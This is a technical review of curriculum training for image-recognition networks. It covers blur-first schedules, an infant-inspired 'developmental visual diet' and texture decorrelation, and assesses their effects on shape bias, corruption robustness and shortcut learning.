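The gains may be small because adversarial perturbations don't rely only on fine detail. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that the middle and high frequencies of a perturbation caused most of the errors in standard networks, while the low and middle frequencies caused most of them in adversarially trained networks. Learning to manage without fine detail might therefore help a standard network a little, but it would not protect against the low-frequency changes that still fool a network after adversarial training.

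A more direct test also gives little evidence that blur protects against attacks. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) started from networks trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex. These networks were harder to attack and relied more on low frequencies. To test whether that reliance caused the robustness, the researchers pushed other networks towards low frequencies by scrambling the remaining frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. Reliance on low frequencies rose far more than it had in the brain-guided networks, but robustness improved only modestly at best. When they instead filtered the images, as a blur curriculum does, robustness did not improve. They mixed the altered images in throughout training, so showing blurred images first could still help, but only because of the order.

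### Does the order matter?

Raj and colleagues argue that it does, based on variants of their curriculum for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Schedule | Clean error | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Visual Acuity Curriculum | 6.6% | 17.6% |
| Equal blur stages: 20 passes at σ = 2, then 20 at σ = 1 | 7.1% | 18.0% |
| A constant 20% of images blurred at σ = 2 | 6.2% | 18.0% |
| Share of images blurred at σ = 2 falls gradually | 6.3% | 20.3% |
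| 20 passes at σ = 2, then 180 sharp, no replay | 20.2% | 23.5% |
| Reversed: 13 sharp passes, 27 at σ = 1, 160 at σ = 2 | 15.0% | 36.0% |

The most informative comparison is with the constant 20%, which has no order. The curriculum's corruption error was 0.4 points lower and its clean error was 0.5 points higher. These differences are too small to support a conclusion, because the same curriculum's corruption error, with the same network and data, differed by 1.2 points between the first set of runs (18.8%) and this one (17.6%).

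The constant mix isn't a proper shuffled-order control either, because it contains fewer blurred images and only one level of blur. A matching control would blur about 16% of the images at σ = 2 and 20% at σ = 1 throughout training. Without that control, the small remaining difference could easily come from the amount of blur rather than the order.

Raj and colleagues take the reversed schedule's poor score as evidence that training should start with blurred images. But the network trained on that schedule saw mainly strongly blurred images for the last 80% of its training, and most of the test images were sharper. Almost any network would do badly after that, whatever it had seen in its first 13 passes.

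The run without replay is harder to explain. After 180 passes on sharp images, the network still got 20.2% of sharp test images wrong, almost four times the error of standard training. Raj and colleagues think that without replay, the network forgets what it learned from blurred images. But that would raise its error on blurred images, not on the sharp ones it had just trained on. The work on critical periods described below also suggests that 20 passes on blurred images shouldn't do so much damage. A fault in the run, or a learning rate that suited the other schedules better, seems at least as likely, and the result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

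Other researchers have run cleaner tests of training order, mostly to study human vision. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* recounts an earlier face recognition experiment, in which training on blurred and then sharp faces produced broader visual filters and the best results across different levels of blur. In *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019) repeated that experiment and added a control it had lacked, a network trained on blurred and sharp faces mixed together for the same number of steps. The mixed network did better than the blur-first network at every level of blur. They then trained one network for 250 passes on blurred images followed by 500 on the mixture, and another for only the 500 mixed passes. The second network did better, despite having less training.

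Results for object recognition are similar. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, reduced the blur in steps from σ = 4 to zero and trained only on sharp images for the last third of the run. The network became barely more tolerant of blur than one trained on sharp images throughout. Another network, trained with a random half of the images blurred throughout, became about as tolerant of blur as people are. This mixture raised shape bias only slightly, leaving it far below the human level. Shape bias is one of the few measurements here that bear on which cues a network prefers, and the small gain came from training without a coarse-to-fine order.

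In *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck (2021) trained an ImageNet network on four increasingly sharp versions of the images and then on the originals. Accuracy on the blurriest images fell to 0% as soon as the second version replaced the first. When they kept some of the earlier images in every later stage, the network ended with 32% accuracy on the blurriest images, but its accuracy on ordinary ones was 51%, compared with 60% after standard training. They also found no differences in how networks trained in these different ways represented ordinary images.

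One paper, *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, reports a benefit from early blur that did not depend on keeping blurred images in later training. But most of the evidence suggests that networks tolerate blur because they continue to train on it, and that training on it first makes little difference.

### Can early blur do lasting harm?

In the experiments so far, the benefits of early blur faded without replay, but its costs may last longer. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) compared early blur to a cataract in infancy, which can permanently damage eyesight if surgeons remove it too late. They removed fine detail from CIFAR-10 images by shrinking them to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarging them again. They trained each network on these blurred images for some number of passes, then on sharp images for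 160 more, the same number of sharp passes as a network that had never seen blur.

If the blur lasted longer than the first 40 to 60 passes, the final network was much worse, with up to three times the error. Achille and colleagues also blurred the images for 40 passes at different points in training. Blurring did the most damage during the early period of rapid learning and little or none late in training.

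Turning the images upside down or scrambling the labels in the first stage left no lasting damage, which is mildly encouraging for label curricula. Replacing the images with pure noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest this is because the network learns from blur that images have no fine structure, whereas it learns nothing about images from noise. They also measured how strongly each layer's weights affected the output. Networks trained normally relied most on their middle layers. Early training on blurred images shifted this reliance to the top layers, and if the blur lasted too long, the middle layers remained underdeveloped even after the images became sharp.

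This result gives the third link in the coarse-to-fine hypothesis less support than it first appears to. The early stage had an effect that later training didn't erase, but that effect was a loss of accuracy. Achille and colleagues did not test whether the damaged networks relied less on texture or were harder to fool.

The damage is also largely avoidable. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced it with a ResNet-18 and then changed the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. In the usual set-up, the rate shrinks by 3% after every pass. After 100 passes on blurred images, it is about 5% of its starting value, so the network can change only slowly when training on sharp images begins. Resetting the rate to its starting value at that point removed almost all of the damage.

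Achille and colleagues had rejected this explanation because they saw the same effect with a constant learning rate. But that rate was only 0.001, compared with a starting rate of 0.05 in their main experiment, and Pawlak's results suggest that a rate this low would itself make recovery difficult. He also found that more severe blur did more harm, and that moderate Gaussian blur reduced accuracy by less than two points even without the reset.

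Raj and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Achille and colleagues, although Raj and colleagues present their curriculum as a challenge to the critical-period view. Their blurred stages lasted 40 passes, at the lower end of the range that Achille and colleagues identified, and most of those passes used only mild blur. Error on clean images still rose, and it rose further when they lengthened the blurred stages, reaching 9.0% when blur took up 40% of training. Raj and colleagues also measured performance on damaged images, which Achille and colleagues didn't. Early blur can reduce accuracy on clean images while the blurred examples, whether shown early or late, improve tolerance of damage.

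Wang and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with a strict critical period. They trained their networks on only low frequencies for up to three quarters of the run, and accuracy fell by less than one point. They used a transformer, a much larger dataset and a different filter, any of which could explain the difference. Together with Pawlak's results, this suggests that starting with blur risks lasting harm only under particular training settings.

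### Speed from the curriculum, robustness from the noise

*FastDINOv2* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar curriculum to DINOv2, a method for training image models without labels. In DINOv2, one network learns to match another's output for different crops of the same image. Researchers then freeze the trained model and fit a simple classifier to its features. For the first 75% of training, FastDINOv2 uses images at half their normal width and height, which removes the high frequencies. For the rest, it uses full-size images and covers a random square patch of each one with noise.

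Zhang and colleagues tested the two ingredients separately and together on a version of ImageNet-100, using 19 kinds of image damage.

| Training method | Passes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 250 | 78.6% | 46.8% |
| Curriculum only | 200 | 78.4% | 46.6% |
| Standard | 200 | 73.5% | 39.3% |
| Noise patches only | 200 | 74.1% | 44.9% |
| Curriculum and noise patches | 200 | 78.4% | 52.9% |

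Training with the curriculum matched the clean accuracy of the 250-pass baseline in 13.9 hours instead of 24. After the same number of passes, the curriculum model also did better on damaged images, but only because it had learned more by then. At equal clean accuracy, it had no advantage on damaged images.

The robustness came from the noise patches, which added about six points with or without the curriculum. Four of the 19 kinds of damage were forms of noise, and they account for about 85% of the combined method's improvement over the 250-pass baseline. The average gain on the other 15 was 1.1 points.

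Compared with the 250-pass baseline, the curriculum improved accuracy on images with fog or altered contrast, which mainly disturb low frequencies, and reduced it on noisy images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model relied more on high frequencies after the curriculum, although one caption in their paper states the opposite. They attribute the increase to the final stage, when fine detail is added. If they are right, starting with coarse images doesn't ensure that a model will rely mainly on coarse features at the end of training.

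The first stage can also be too coarse. With images of 64 × 64 pixels instead of 112 × 112, final accuracy dropped to 70.6%, and training time was almost the same. Starting with low-frequency images also doesn't speed up every method. Zhang and colleagues note that *EfficientTrain++* (2024), the successor to *EfficientTrain*, found no faster convergence with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2.

On the full ImageNet dataset with a larger model, the combined method cut training time from 16.6 days to 10.3. Clean accuracy fell from 77.8% to 76.2%. Robustness was almost unchanged, even with the noise patches. The error on damaged images was 56.7%, compared with 56.5% for standard training.

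## Staging sharpness, contrast and colour together

Newborns see blurred outlines, miss faint contrasts and barely perceive colour. The developmental visual diet is a curriculum that applies all three limitations to training images and eases them together at the pace at which human sight matures. A team led by Tim Kietzmann at Osnabrück University, with colleagues at the Freie Universität Berlin, released it in 2025. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de IA inspirado en el desarrollo infantil podría acercar la* (2026). Networks trained this way relied much more on shape than on texture. The team also included a shuffled-order control, so the study offers better evidence about the effect of training order than most work on blur alone.

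### From infant eyesight to training images

Kietzmann's team collected published measurements of human sight from birth to age 25 and fitted a curve to each ability. During training, a clock converts the number of passes through the data into an age in months. The curves then determine three changes to every image:

1. Blur follows visual acuity, which opticians measure with an eye chart. For an image w pixels wide and an acuity a, written as a fraction such as 20/20, the blur has standard deviation σ = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100 · a). In an image 224 pixels wide, σ is 9 pixels at 20/600, roughly a newborn's acuity. It falls to 1.5 pixels at 20/100 and 0.3 at 20/20, which leaves the image almost untouched.
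2. A contrast threshold removes faint waves. The program splits the image into waves of different widths and deletes those with power below T = P · β · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1). Here P is the power of the strongest wave, and C is contrast sensitivity at age t as a share of its adult level. The setting β fixes the threshold at birth, and λ controls how quickly it falls later.
3. Colour fades in. Each pixel is a mixture of its grey and coloured versions, (1 − S) · grey + S · colour, and S rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood.

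With β = 0.0001 and C close to zero, the threshold deletes every wave with less than one ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. As C approaches 1, the threshold approaches zero and the faint waves return.

The threshold deletes weak waves of any width, so it can remove faint, broad mottling that blur would leave. It also removes much of the fine detail in ordinary photographs, because their narrow waves are usually weak.

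Starting training with grey images could hide a colour shortcut, as the first step of the coarse-to-fine hypothesis requires. A network can't use the green of a field if the image is grey, although it may still use the field's brightness or layout.

### A strong preference for shape

The main tests used ResNet-50 networks trained on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Standard training gave a shape bias of 0.34. The slowest-maturing version of the diet, DVD-S, raised it to 0.90. The fastest, DVD-P, raised it to 0.70 and increased ordinary accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%, so a network can prefer shape more strongly without losing accuracy.

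The team chose β, λ and the speed of the clock by trying combinations on a smaller dataset and comparing the trade-off between accuracy and shape bias, so shape bias was partly a target of the tuning as well as a result. But shape bias also rose when the team used the same settings on larger datasets, on other network designs and in training without labels. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* likewise reports more human-like processing of overall shape after an infant-like progression of images.

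A network can also score well on shape bias without being good at recognising shapes. One established way to raise the score is to use style transfer to repaint the training images in varied textures, so that texture no longer reveals the class. Researchers also use style transfer to make the test images for shape bias, so the test resembles the training.

Kietzmann's team therefore added a test with hidden shapes. In each image, a scene such as a market or an ocean is laid out to form one of 16 shapes, such as a cat or a guitar. The standard network identified the hidden shape in 8.7% of the images, and the diet-trained network did so in 36.2%. A network trained with style transfer reached 14.3%, despite its high shape bias. The diet evidently taught the network something about overall form that style transfer didn't, though the network still missed almost two thirds of the shapes.

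Larger and newer networks still have this problem. Deutschlandfunk's *Studie* (2026) describes a comparison of more than 200 networks with people, led by the neuroscientist Biyu He. All the networks did worse than people when shown only a silhouette. When the researchers filled the outlines of cats and butterflies with small crosses, most networks labelled the images as crosswords, window grilles or chain mail. According to cash.ch's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, models trained on both images and text were generally more human-like but lost that advantage when the test disrupted or isolated the overall shape.

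Preferring shape differs from avoiding shortcuts, because some textures are core features. A leopard's spots, for example, predict "leopard" both in training and in use. The scenes in the hidden-shape test look more like a background shortcut, but they never predicted those shapes during training. Kietzmann's team trained on three general photograph collections, none built around a known shortcut. Training with the diet on Waterbirds or Colored MNIST would test shortcut avoidance much more directly.

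### Contrast did more than blur

To separate the effects of the three changes, the team trained a network on every combination of them. Blur alone gave a shape bias of 0.41, only slightly above the 0.34 of standard training. The contrast threshold alone gave 0.73, and all three changes together gave 0.85. The blur result fits the earlier evidence that blur schedules have little effect on shape bias.

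The team's explanation is that strong, broad waves carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones carry little beyond texture. Blur keeps both kinds, whereas the contrast threshold keeps mainly the strong ones. Gentler versions of the threshold, which reduced weak waves instead of deleting them, gave similar results, so the threshold doesn't seem to work only by leaving artefacts in the images.

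Contrast sensitivity also matures more slowly than acuity, so the network trained on contrast alone saw noticeably altered images for longer than the one trained on blur alone. This extra exposure could explain part of the gap. Stretching the blur schedule to the same length would help test this. Repeated runs would also help, since the team trained only one network for each combination.

Contrast was also the most useful change for robustness. By itself, it helped against most kinds of image damage and against adversarial attacks. Blur and colour by themselves helped mainly with blurred or compressed images and did little against noise or bad weather.

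### The shuffled-order control

The shuffled-order control used DVD-B, an intermediate version of the diet. The team trained three networks with the ages in order, from newborn to 25 years, and three with the ages in random order. They measured the networks' choices as training went on.

The networks trained in chronological order developed a strong shape bias by an age of 20 months, only ten passes into training. Their shape bias then stayed above that of the shuffled networks, and they chose the shape more often and the texture less often through the middle and later parts of the schedule.

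This is the most direct evidence so far that a coarse-to-fine order can change which cues a network prefers. The ordered and shuffled networks saw the same range of degraded images, so extra variety can't explain the difference between them. Variety can still explain much of the rise above standard training, because shuffling removes the order but keeps the degraded images.

Comparisons partway through the schedule are not entirely fair, because the networks have seen equivalent data only at the end. After 50 passes, a chronological network has trained only on images for ages up to about eight, while a shuffled one has trained on a mixture of all ages. By the end, the chronological network has just trained on clear images, which may help it recognise more shapes in the clear test images. But recent practice on clear images should also make texture easier to use, and the chronological networks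 chose texture less often, so recency is unlikely to explain the whole result.

The control measured choices between shape and texture, so it doesn't show that order improved robustness to attacks. It also followed the networks only to age 25, when the images reach full quality. A difference at that point shows that order matters during the coarse stage, but the third link in the hypothesis requires the difference to last through a long fine stage.

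### How long the images stayed coarse

The speed of the clock determines how many of the 300 passes are left for undegraded images. The table assumes that images stay at adult quality after age 25.

| Version | Months of age per pass | Passes to reach age 25 | Passes left | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD-S | 1 | 300 | 0 | 0.90 |
| DVD-B | 2 | 150 | 150 | 0.85 |
| DVD-P | 4 | 75 | 225 | 0.70 |

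DVD-S has the strongest shape bias, at 0.90, but no separate fine stage. Its images improve throughout training and are only mildly degraded towards the end, but they reach adult quality only as training stops. Its score is therefore weak evidence that a preference for shape survives training on undegraded images. DVD-P is more informative because it spends three quarters of the run on undegraded images and still has about twice the shape bias of standard training.

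The networks may have kept this early preference for shape partly because the team trained them slowly, with a learning rate of only 0.0001. Pawlak linked low learning rates to poor recovery from early blur, and low rates could also make an early shape preference hard to lose. Repeating the experiment with a higher rate in the fine stage would test this.

All the networks, including the standard ones, trained with random blurring, greying and changes of brightness, so the fine stage also contained some altered images. These could have acted as a mild form of replay. Any such effect didn't depend on the random blurring, because shape bias was similar when the team left it out.

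*The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* compared 146 children and adolescents with nine adults on distorted images and found that human robustness is essentially in place by age five, so people don't appear to need 25 years of gradual improvement. DVD-B reaches age five at pass 30. Slower versions of the diet nevertheless gave the networks a stronger shape bias, so the schedule may work for a different reason than the one that makes children robust. The versions also differ in their contrast settings, so the effect of speed is hard to isolate.

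### Resistance to very small attacks

On severely damaged images, diet-trained networks were about twice as accurate as standard networks when the damage was noise, blur or bad weather, and three to four times as accurate when it was compression or a similar loss of quality.

They also did better against adversarial attacks. The table shows accuracy at the highest strength that the team tested.

| Attack | Standard training | DVD-B |
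|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (one step) | 17% | 40% |
| Fast gradient method (one step) | 13% | 32% |
| PGD (repeated steps) | 11% | 39% |

These gains are large, but the attacks were tiny. The highest strength for PGD was ε = 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, and saving the attacked image in that format would round the change away. The common limit of 8/255 is 31 times as large, so the result can't be compared with standard robustness scores.

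The team gives the attack sizes but not the number of PGD steps, and it didn't use AutoAttack. PGD lowered the diet-trained network's accuracy by only one point more than the one-step attack did, compared with six points for the standard network. With such small perturbations, a single step may find most of the harmful changes. Too few PGD steps, or misleading gradients, could also explain the one-point gap. Stronger attacks at several larger sizes would show whether the network is robust or the test was too weak.

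The study also describes random Gaussian, uniform and salt-and-pepper noise as black-box attacks, which don't use the network's internal workings. Optimised black-box attacks search for a harmful change by observing the network's outputs, but random noise involves no search, so these results belong with the tests on damaged images. The diet-trained network was about 50% more accurate than the standard one under the strongest Gaussian and uniform noise, and about three times as accurate under salt-and-pepper noise.

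For comparison, Kietzmann's team adversarially trained networks with perturbations of 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255. These networks performed well against gradient attacks but poorly against random noise. The diet-trained network was about twice as accurate as they were under strong salt-and-pepper noise. Training on the diet also took less than a quarter of the computation of adversarial training and produced a stronger shape bias.

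The diet is a promising, low-compute way to make a network tolerate noise and other accidental damage, but it hasn't been shown to replace adversarial training against a deliberate attacker. The largest perturbation used in adversarial training was about 16 times the largest PGD attack on the diet-trained networks. The experiments also didn't include attacks on networks trained on the shuffled diet, so even the gain against small attacks may come from the degraded images rather than their order.

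### Infant-like training on video

Cai, Lin and colleagues tested a related curriculum in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025, presented at CVPR 2026). It includes the longer fine stage missing from the shuffled-order control above. They trained networks on video without labels, then trained simple classifiers on the resulting features.

The curriculum reduces blur from σ = 4 to zero in images 224 pixels wide and raises colour saturation from 20–36% to 84–100%. It also encourages the network to represent neighbouring video frames similarly, because they usually show the same object from slightly different angles. It has no contrast threshold. Colour is never absent, so a colour shortcut would be fainter in the first stage but could still predict the class perfectly.

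Cai and colleagues first tested the stages without a long fine stage. They measured corruption error relative to AlexNet, an older network that scores 100. With the colour schedule alone, one network had an error of 84.8. Shuffling the same stages gave 87.3, and full colour throughout gave 90.8. The altered colours therefore account for 3.5 points of the improvement and their order for another 2.5. Reversing the schedule gave 94.1, but that network finished training on faded images, which puts it at a disadvantage on normal ones.

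The full method uses the infant-like stages for the first 30 of 100 passes, and 25 of those 30 include blur. The other 70 passes use standard images with the usual random alterations. The shuffled version mixes the early stages together, then also moves on to standard images. This design tests whether any effect of the early order lasts through later training.

The table shows results for networks trained on about 35,000 frames from a camera worn by one child. Each cell gives the staged, shuffled and standard results in that order. SimCLR and DINO are methods of learning without labels.

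| Method and network | Corruption error | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, transformer | 79.0 / 85.5 / 86.9 | 29.1% / 21.1% / 19.8% |
| SimCLR, ResNet | 77.1 / 86.4 / 85.7 | 45.1% / 34.2% / 41.1% |
| DINO, transformer | 76.0 / 81.0 / 79.6 | 19.2% / 10.1% / 19.1% |
| DINO, ResNet | 80.4 / 100.3 / 91.8 | 24.0% / 21.7% / 19.3% |

The staged networks had lower corruption error than the shuffled ones in all four comparisons, by 5 to 20 points, which supports a lasting effect of order. In three of the four, however, the shuffled network also did worse than the standard one, so part of the gap reflects harm from shuffling. In another experiment, with 50 object categories, a shuffled DINO transformer reached 16.8% accuracy, compared with 80.2% for the staged network and 80.4% for the standard one. Accuracy that low looks more like a result of unstable training than of a preference for the wrong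 cues.

When training SimCLR, Cai and colleagues changed the temperature along with the images, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 over the stages. The temperature controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the hardest comparisons between images, and lowering it could have helped the curriculum. This change can't explain the DINO results, because they kept DINO's temperature fixed.

The shape-bias figures aren't comparable with those for the developmental visual diet. Cai and colleagues divided each network's shape choices by the number of images that at least one of the three networks had classified by shape or texture, so an answer that matches neither cue can lower a network's score. The curriculum raised shape bias over standard training by 9.3 points for one network but only 0.1 for another. It raised accuracy on silhouettes from 51.1% to 62.2% with the DINO transformer but lowered it from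 54.4% to 41.1% with the SimCLR ResNet. Both tests covered only three kinds of object.

Cai and colleagues suggest that the lower corruption error reflects less shortcut learning, but they didn't test a known shortcut or run any adversarial attacks. When they lengthened the early phase from 30% to 70% of training, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 73.1%.

The advantage over standard training may also come from the video component, since standard training didn't group neighbouring frames. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) trained transformers on the views an agent sees as it moves through a scene. The networks shifted from relying on colour to relying on shape, and controlled experiments traced this shift to seeing many views of the same object. A network may therefore learn to use shape by seeing varied views, even if its first images aren't blurred or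 grey.

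## Making a shortcut unreliable early, and what later training undoes

A coarse first stage can leave a shortcut intact. Blurring an image, for example, preserves the green of a field. Decorrelation keeps the cue visible but breaks its link to the label, for instance by pasting cows onto grass, sand and snow at random. Park and colleagues compared the two approaches, then tested whether the benefit of early decorrelation lasts when later training data contains the shortcut again. When they trained whole networks on photographs, most of the benefit disappeared after one pass through such data.

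### How much a texture gives away

With K equally common classes and a match probability of p, the texture in one of their images gives this many bits of information about the object:

I = log₂ K + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(K − 1))

As in the earlier example of grass and sand, this is the uncertainty about the label (3.32 bits for ten classes) minus the uncertainty that remains once the cue is known. If the texture matches the object 75% of the time, 1.60 bits remain, so the texture gives 1.72 bits. It gives nothing at 10%, where the two agree only by chance, and all 3.32 bits at 100%.

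This formula doesn't include image quality. If a network can still tell ten blurred textures apart, they carry as much information about the label as ten sharp ones, so blur weakens a texture shortcut only when it makes the textures hard to distinguish.

### Random textures first

Park and colleagues began with the artificial images of four shapes and four textures. A small convolutional network trained normally on these images had reached 5.6% conflict accuracy. The team tried several first stages of training. One used random textures. Others showed mainly structure, such as silhouettes, masks or edges, and another used degraded images in which the texture still predicted the shape.

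When the convolutional network started with random textures, its accuracy on conflict images rose to 81.2%, and the share of those images it classified by texture fell from 87.9% to 10.2%. It lost less than two points of accuracy on images where the texture still predicted the label. A small transformer's conflict accuracy rose from 3.8% to 64.3% when it started with a mixture of structural views. First stages that made the texture less predictive worked better than those that degraded the images but kept the predictive texture.

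Only the transformer's result comes from something like a coarse-to-fine curriculum. Images with random textures are as detailed as the normal ones, so the convolutional network's gain came from decorrelating texture from the label, without coarsening. The paper also highlights results from a different first stage for each network, so both figures may be the best of several attempts.

### Biased classifiers on fixed features

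For a larger comparison, Park and colleagues blended a texture into each CIFAR-10 photograph. They trained only simple classifiers, using either the raw pixels or the features that one of six pretrained networks computes from these images. The table shows averages over all seven kinds of input. The test images in the last column have no added texture.

| Texture matches object in training | Information | Conflict accuracy | Texture chosen on conflict images | Accuracy without texture |
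|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 bits | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% |
| 25% | 0.13 bits | 55.2% | 9.9% | 66.1% |
| 50% | 0.74 bits | 50.8% | 18.3% | 65.7% |
| 75% | 1.72 bits | 44.9% | 29.3% | 62.7% |
| 100% | 3.32 bits | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% |
| 100%, degraded images | 3.32 bits | 5.6% | 77.3% | 12.9% |

When the texture was wrong a quarter of the time, the classifiers still recognised most of what they could recognise with a random texture. Most of the loss in recognition came when the texture went from 75% to 100% correct.

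Degrading the images was worse than leaving them unchanged. With the texture removed, classifiers trained on degraded images did little better than guessing. The degradation may have obscured the objects more than the textures, much as random noise made networks rely more on colour in the Colored MNIST experiments. Underfitting is an unlikely explanation, because one pretrained transformer reached about 89% accuracy on images with a helpful texture whether it was trained with a 50% match or on degraded images. Its conflict accuracy was 72.5% with the 50% match and 3.7% with degraded images.

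The pattern held for fainter and stronger textures, and for textured digits, where conflict accuracy fell from 58.9% with random textures to 0.5% with perfectly predictive ones. In a smaller test with four classes, removing colour from the textures made little difference.

These results don't test training order. The features were fixed in advance, and each classifier trained in a single stage at a single match rate, so no later stage could overwrite an earlier one. Park and colleagues therefore treat the results as a check on how easily a classifier picks up a shortcut from existing features. They also found that decorrelation worked best on digits when the features made shape easy to detect. A random texture can't help a classifier that has no usable information about the object.

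### One pass with the shortcut

The test that does involve order trained whole networks, a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18, in two stages on the same textured photographs. The first stage used one of the match rates above. In the second, the networks trained for up to 48 passes on images in which the texture was a highly reliable cue. The table shows conflict accuracy, averaged over both networks and three runs of each.

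| Match rate in first stage | Before second stage | After 1 pass | After 48 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 100%, degraded images | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The networks that started with random textures chose the texture on 6.8% of conflict images before training with the shortcut, and on 82.7% after one pass with it. After 48 passes, every network chose the texture on every conflict image, whatever its first stage had been, so starting with random textures delayed shortcut learning but did not prevent it.

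This is the clearest evidence against the third link in the coarse-to-fine hypothesis, and there is a theoretical reason to expect it. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's model, a nearly perfect shortcut keeps the network from learning the core feature, although their theorem doesn't cover a first stage of training without the shortcut.

Easy cues also have an advantage that learning order doesn't remove. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes networks that had to learn both an easy feature and a hard one. The easy feature normally accounted for much more of the variation in the network's internal activity. Training the hard feature to convergence before introducing the easy one narrowed the gap somewhat, but the easy feature still dominated. The easy feature could be read from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy,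 so very little was left to learn. *Representation biases* (2025) also concludes that learning order explains only part of the gap. The comparison with Park and colleagues' networks is loose, because these networks needed both features, whereas a shortcut competes with the core feature.

### Why the synthetic gain looked more durable

The 81.2% on artificial shapes and the 4.7% on photographs may come from networks at very different points in training, which could explain the apparent contradiction. For the photographs, Park and colleagues report results after 0, 1 and 48 passes of shortcut-rich training. For the shapes, the main text of their paper gives neither the length of the final stage nor the match rate in it. The benefit of early decorrelation would persist much more easily if that stage were short or included some exceptions to the shortcut. The 81.2% therefore doesn't establish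 that early decorrelation withstands long training with a perfect shortcut.

An intermediate experiment with textured digits is more informative because we know its final stage was one pass of training biased towards the texture. After that pass, a tiny convolutional network had 63.3% conflict accuracy if the match rate in its first stage was 25%, 12.5% if it was 75%, and 3.2% if it was 100%. A tiny attention-based network scored 95.4% with a first-stage match rate of 25% and 48.0% with a rate of 100%. So a good part of the benefit survived one pass on digits, while almost none survived on photographs.

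Dataset size could explain some of this difference. The digit collection has about 1,800 images, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 for training. If Park and colleagues used both in full with similar batch sizes, one pass through CIFAR-10 contained many times more updates than one pass through the digits.

How well the networks learned the object in the first stage probably matters too. The networks trained on photographs recognised only 30.5% of conflict images before the shortcut came back, although a ResNet-18 can exceed 94% on ordinary CIFAR-10. They were still misclassifying most images, so their training loss was high, and relying on the texture was a quick way to reduce it. A network that already classifies nearly every digit by its shape has a low loss and receives much smaller updates. This explanation is untested. One test would be to extend the first stage on photographs until the networks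 recognise the objects well, and only then restore the shortcut.

### When the later data are less extreme

Real photographs rarely contain a cue as reliable as a planted texture, and a network's early preferences can last longer when it trains on them. In *Learning More by Seeing Less*, Li, Liu and Lee (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on line drawings made from photographs in ten classes, and then on the colour photographs. It reached 73.6% accuracy on the photographs, compared with 68.8% for a network trained only on the colour photographs. Even after the colour stage, the network that started with drawings also chose shape over texture more often in tests where the two conflicted.

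The network lost much of what it had learned about drawings, though. Its accuracy on them fell from 62.6% after the first stage to 29.5% after the second, still above the colour-only network's 16.7%. First stages with photographs repainted in the style of Matisse, Mondrian or Picasso helped less than drawings did, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain. The extra stage might explain part of it, because the networks that started with drawings were trained twice. The paper also recommends training on drawings and photographs together for the best performance, but its results don't include that comparison.

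Natural texture does not perfectly predict the class, so using shape still reduces training errors in the colour stage. This may explain why the preference for shape persisted here and in the fastest version of the developmental visual diet, but collapsed with planted textures.

The later training objective can matter as much as the later data. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that standard fine-tuning on ImageNet reduced CLIP's shape bias, while fine-tuning on the same images with CLIP's original objective, matching images with captions, preserved it. Fine-tuning at higher resolution made the models more accurate on ImageNet but more dependent on texture, so any curriculum that ends by adding fine detail may carry the same risk.

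Gu and Shi (2025), in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, introduced a shortcut only in the second phase of training. A ResNet-18 first learned eight broad CIFAR-100 classes, then four new ones. Every image from two of the new classes had a small magenta square in the corner. Gu and Shi tested five ways of continuing the training and compared them against a network trained from scratch on only the four new classes.

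Covering the square lowered the from-scratch network's accuracy on the two marked classes from 62.8% to 60.8%, so that network had barely relied on the shortcut. Covering it raised accuracy from 60.1% to 67.6% for a network that replayed stored examples from the first phase. The clean first phase didn't increase reliance on the square, but these results are weak evidence that it gave any protection. The square was the same for both classes, so it supplied only one of the two bits needed to choose among four classes. It's also strange that a network did better without a mark that was on every training image of those classes. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the continued networks ended up more or less accurate than the from-scratch one.

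### Freezing what the first stage learned

If later training overwrites good features, an obvious remedy is to freeze them. Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, trained networks first on a task without a shortcut and then on a task with one. In one set of experiments, the shortcut was colour. In the second task, up to 99% of the images in some classes were grey, and up to 99% in the others were coloured. Lee and colleagues then measured how often switching a first-task image between grey and colour changed a correct answer.

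Plain fine-tuning transferred the most colour bias back to the first task, and freezing the network transferred the least. Methods that only restrict changes to the network fell in between, and those that allowed more change transferred more bias. The training sequence is similar to a curriculum, but Lee and colleagues measured the damage to the first task. A frozen network could keep its answers on that task and still use colour for the new one.

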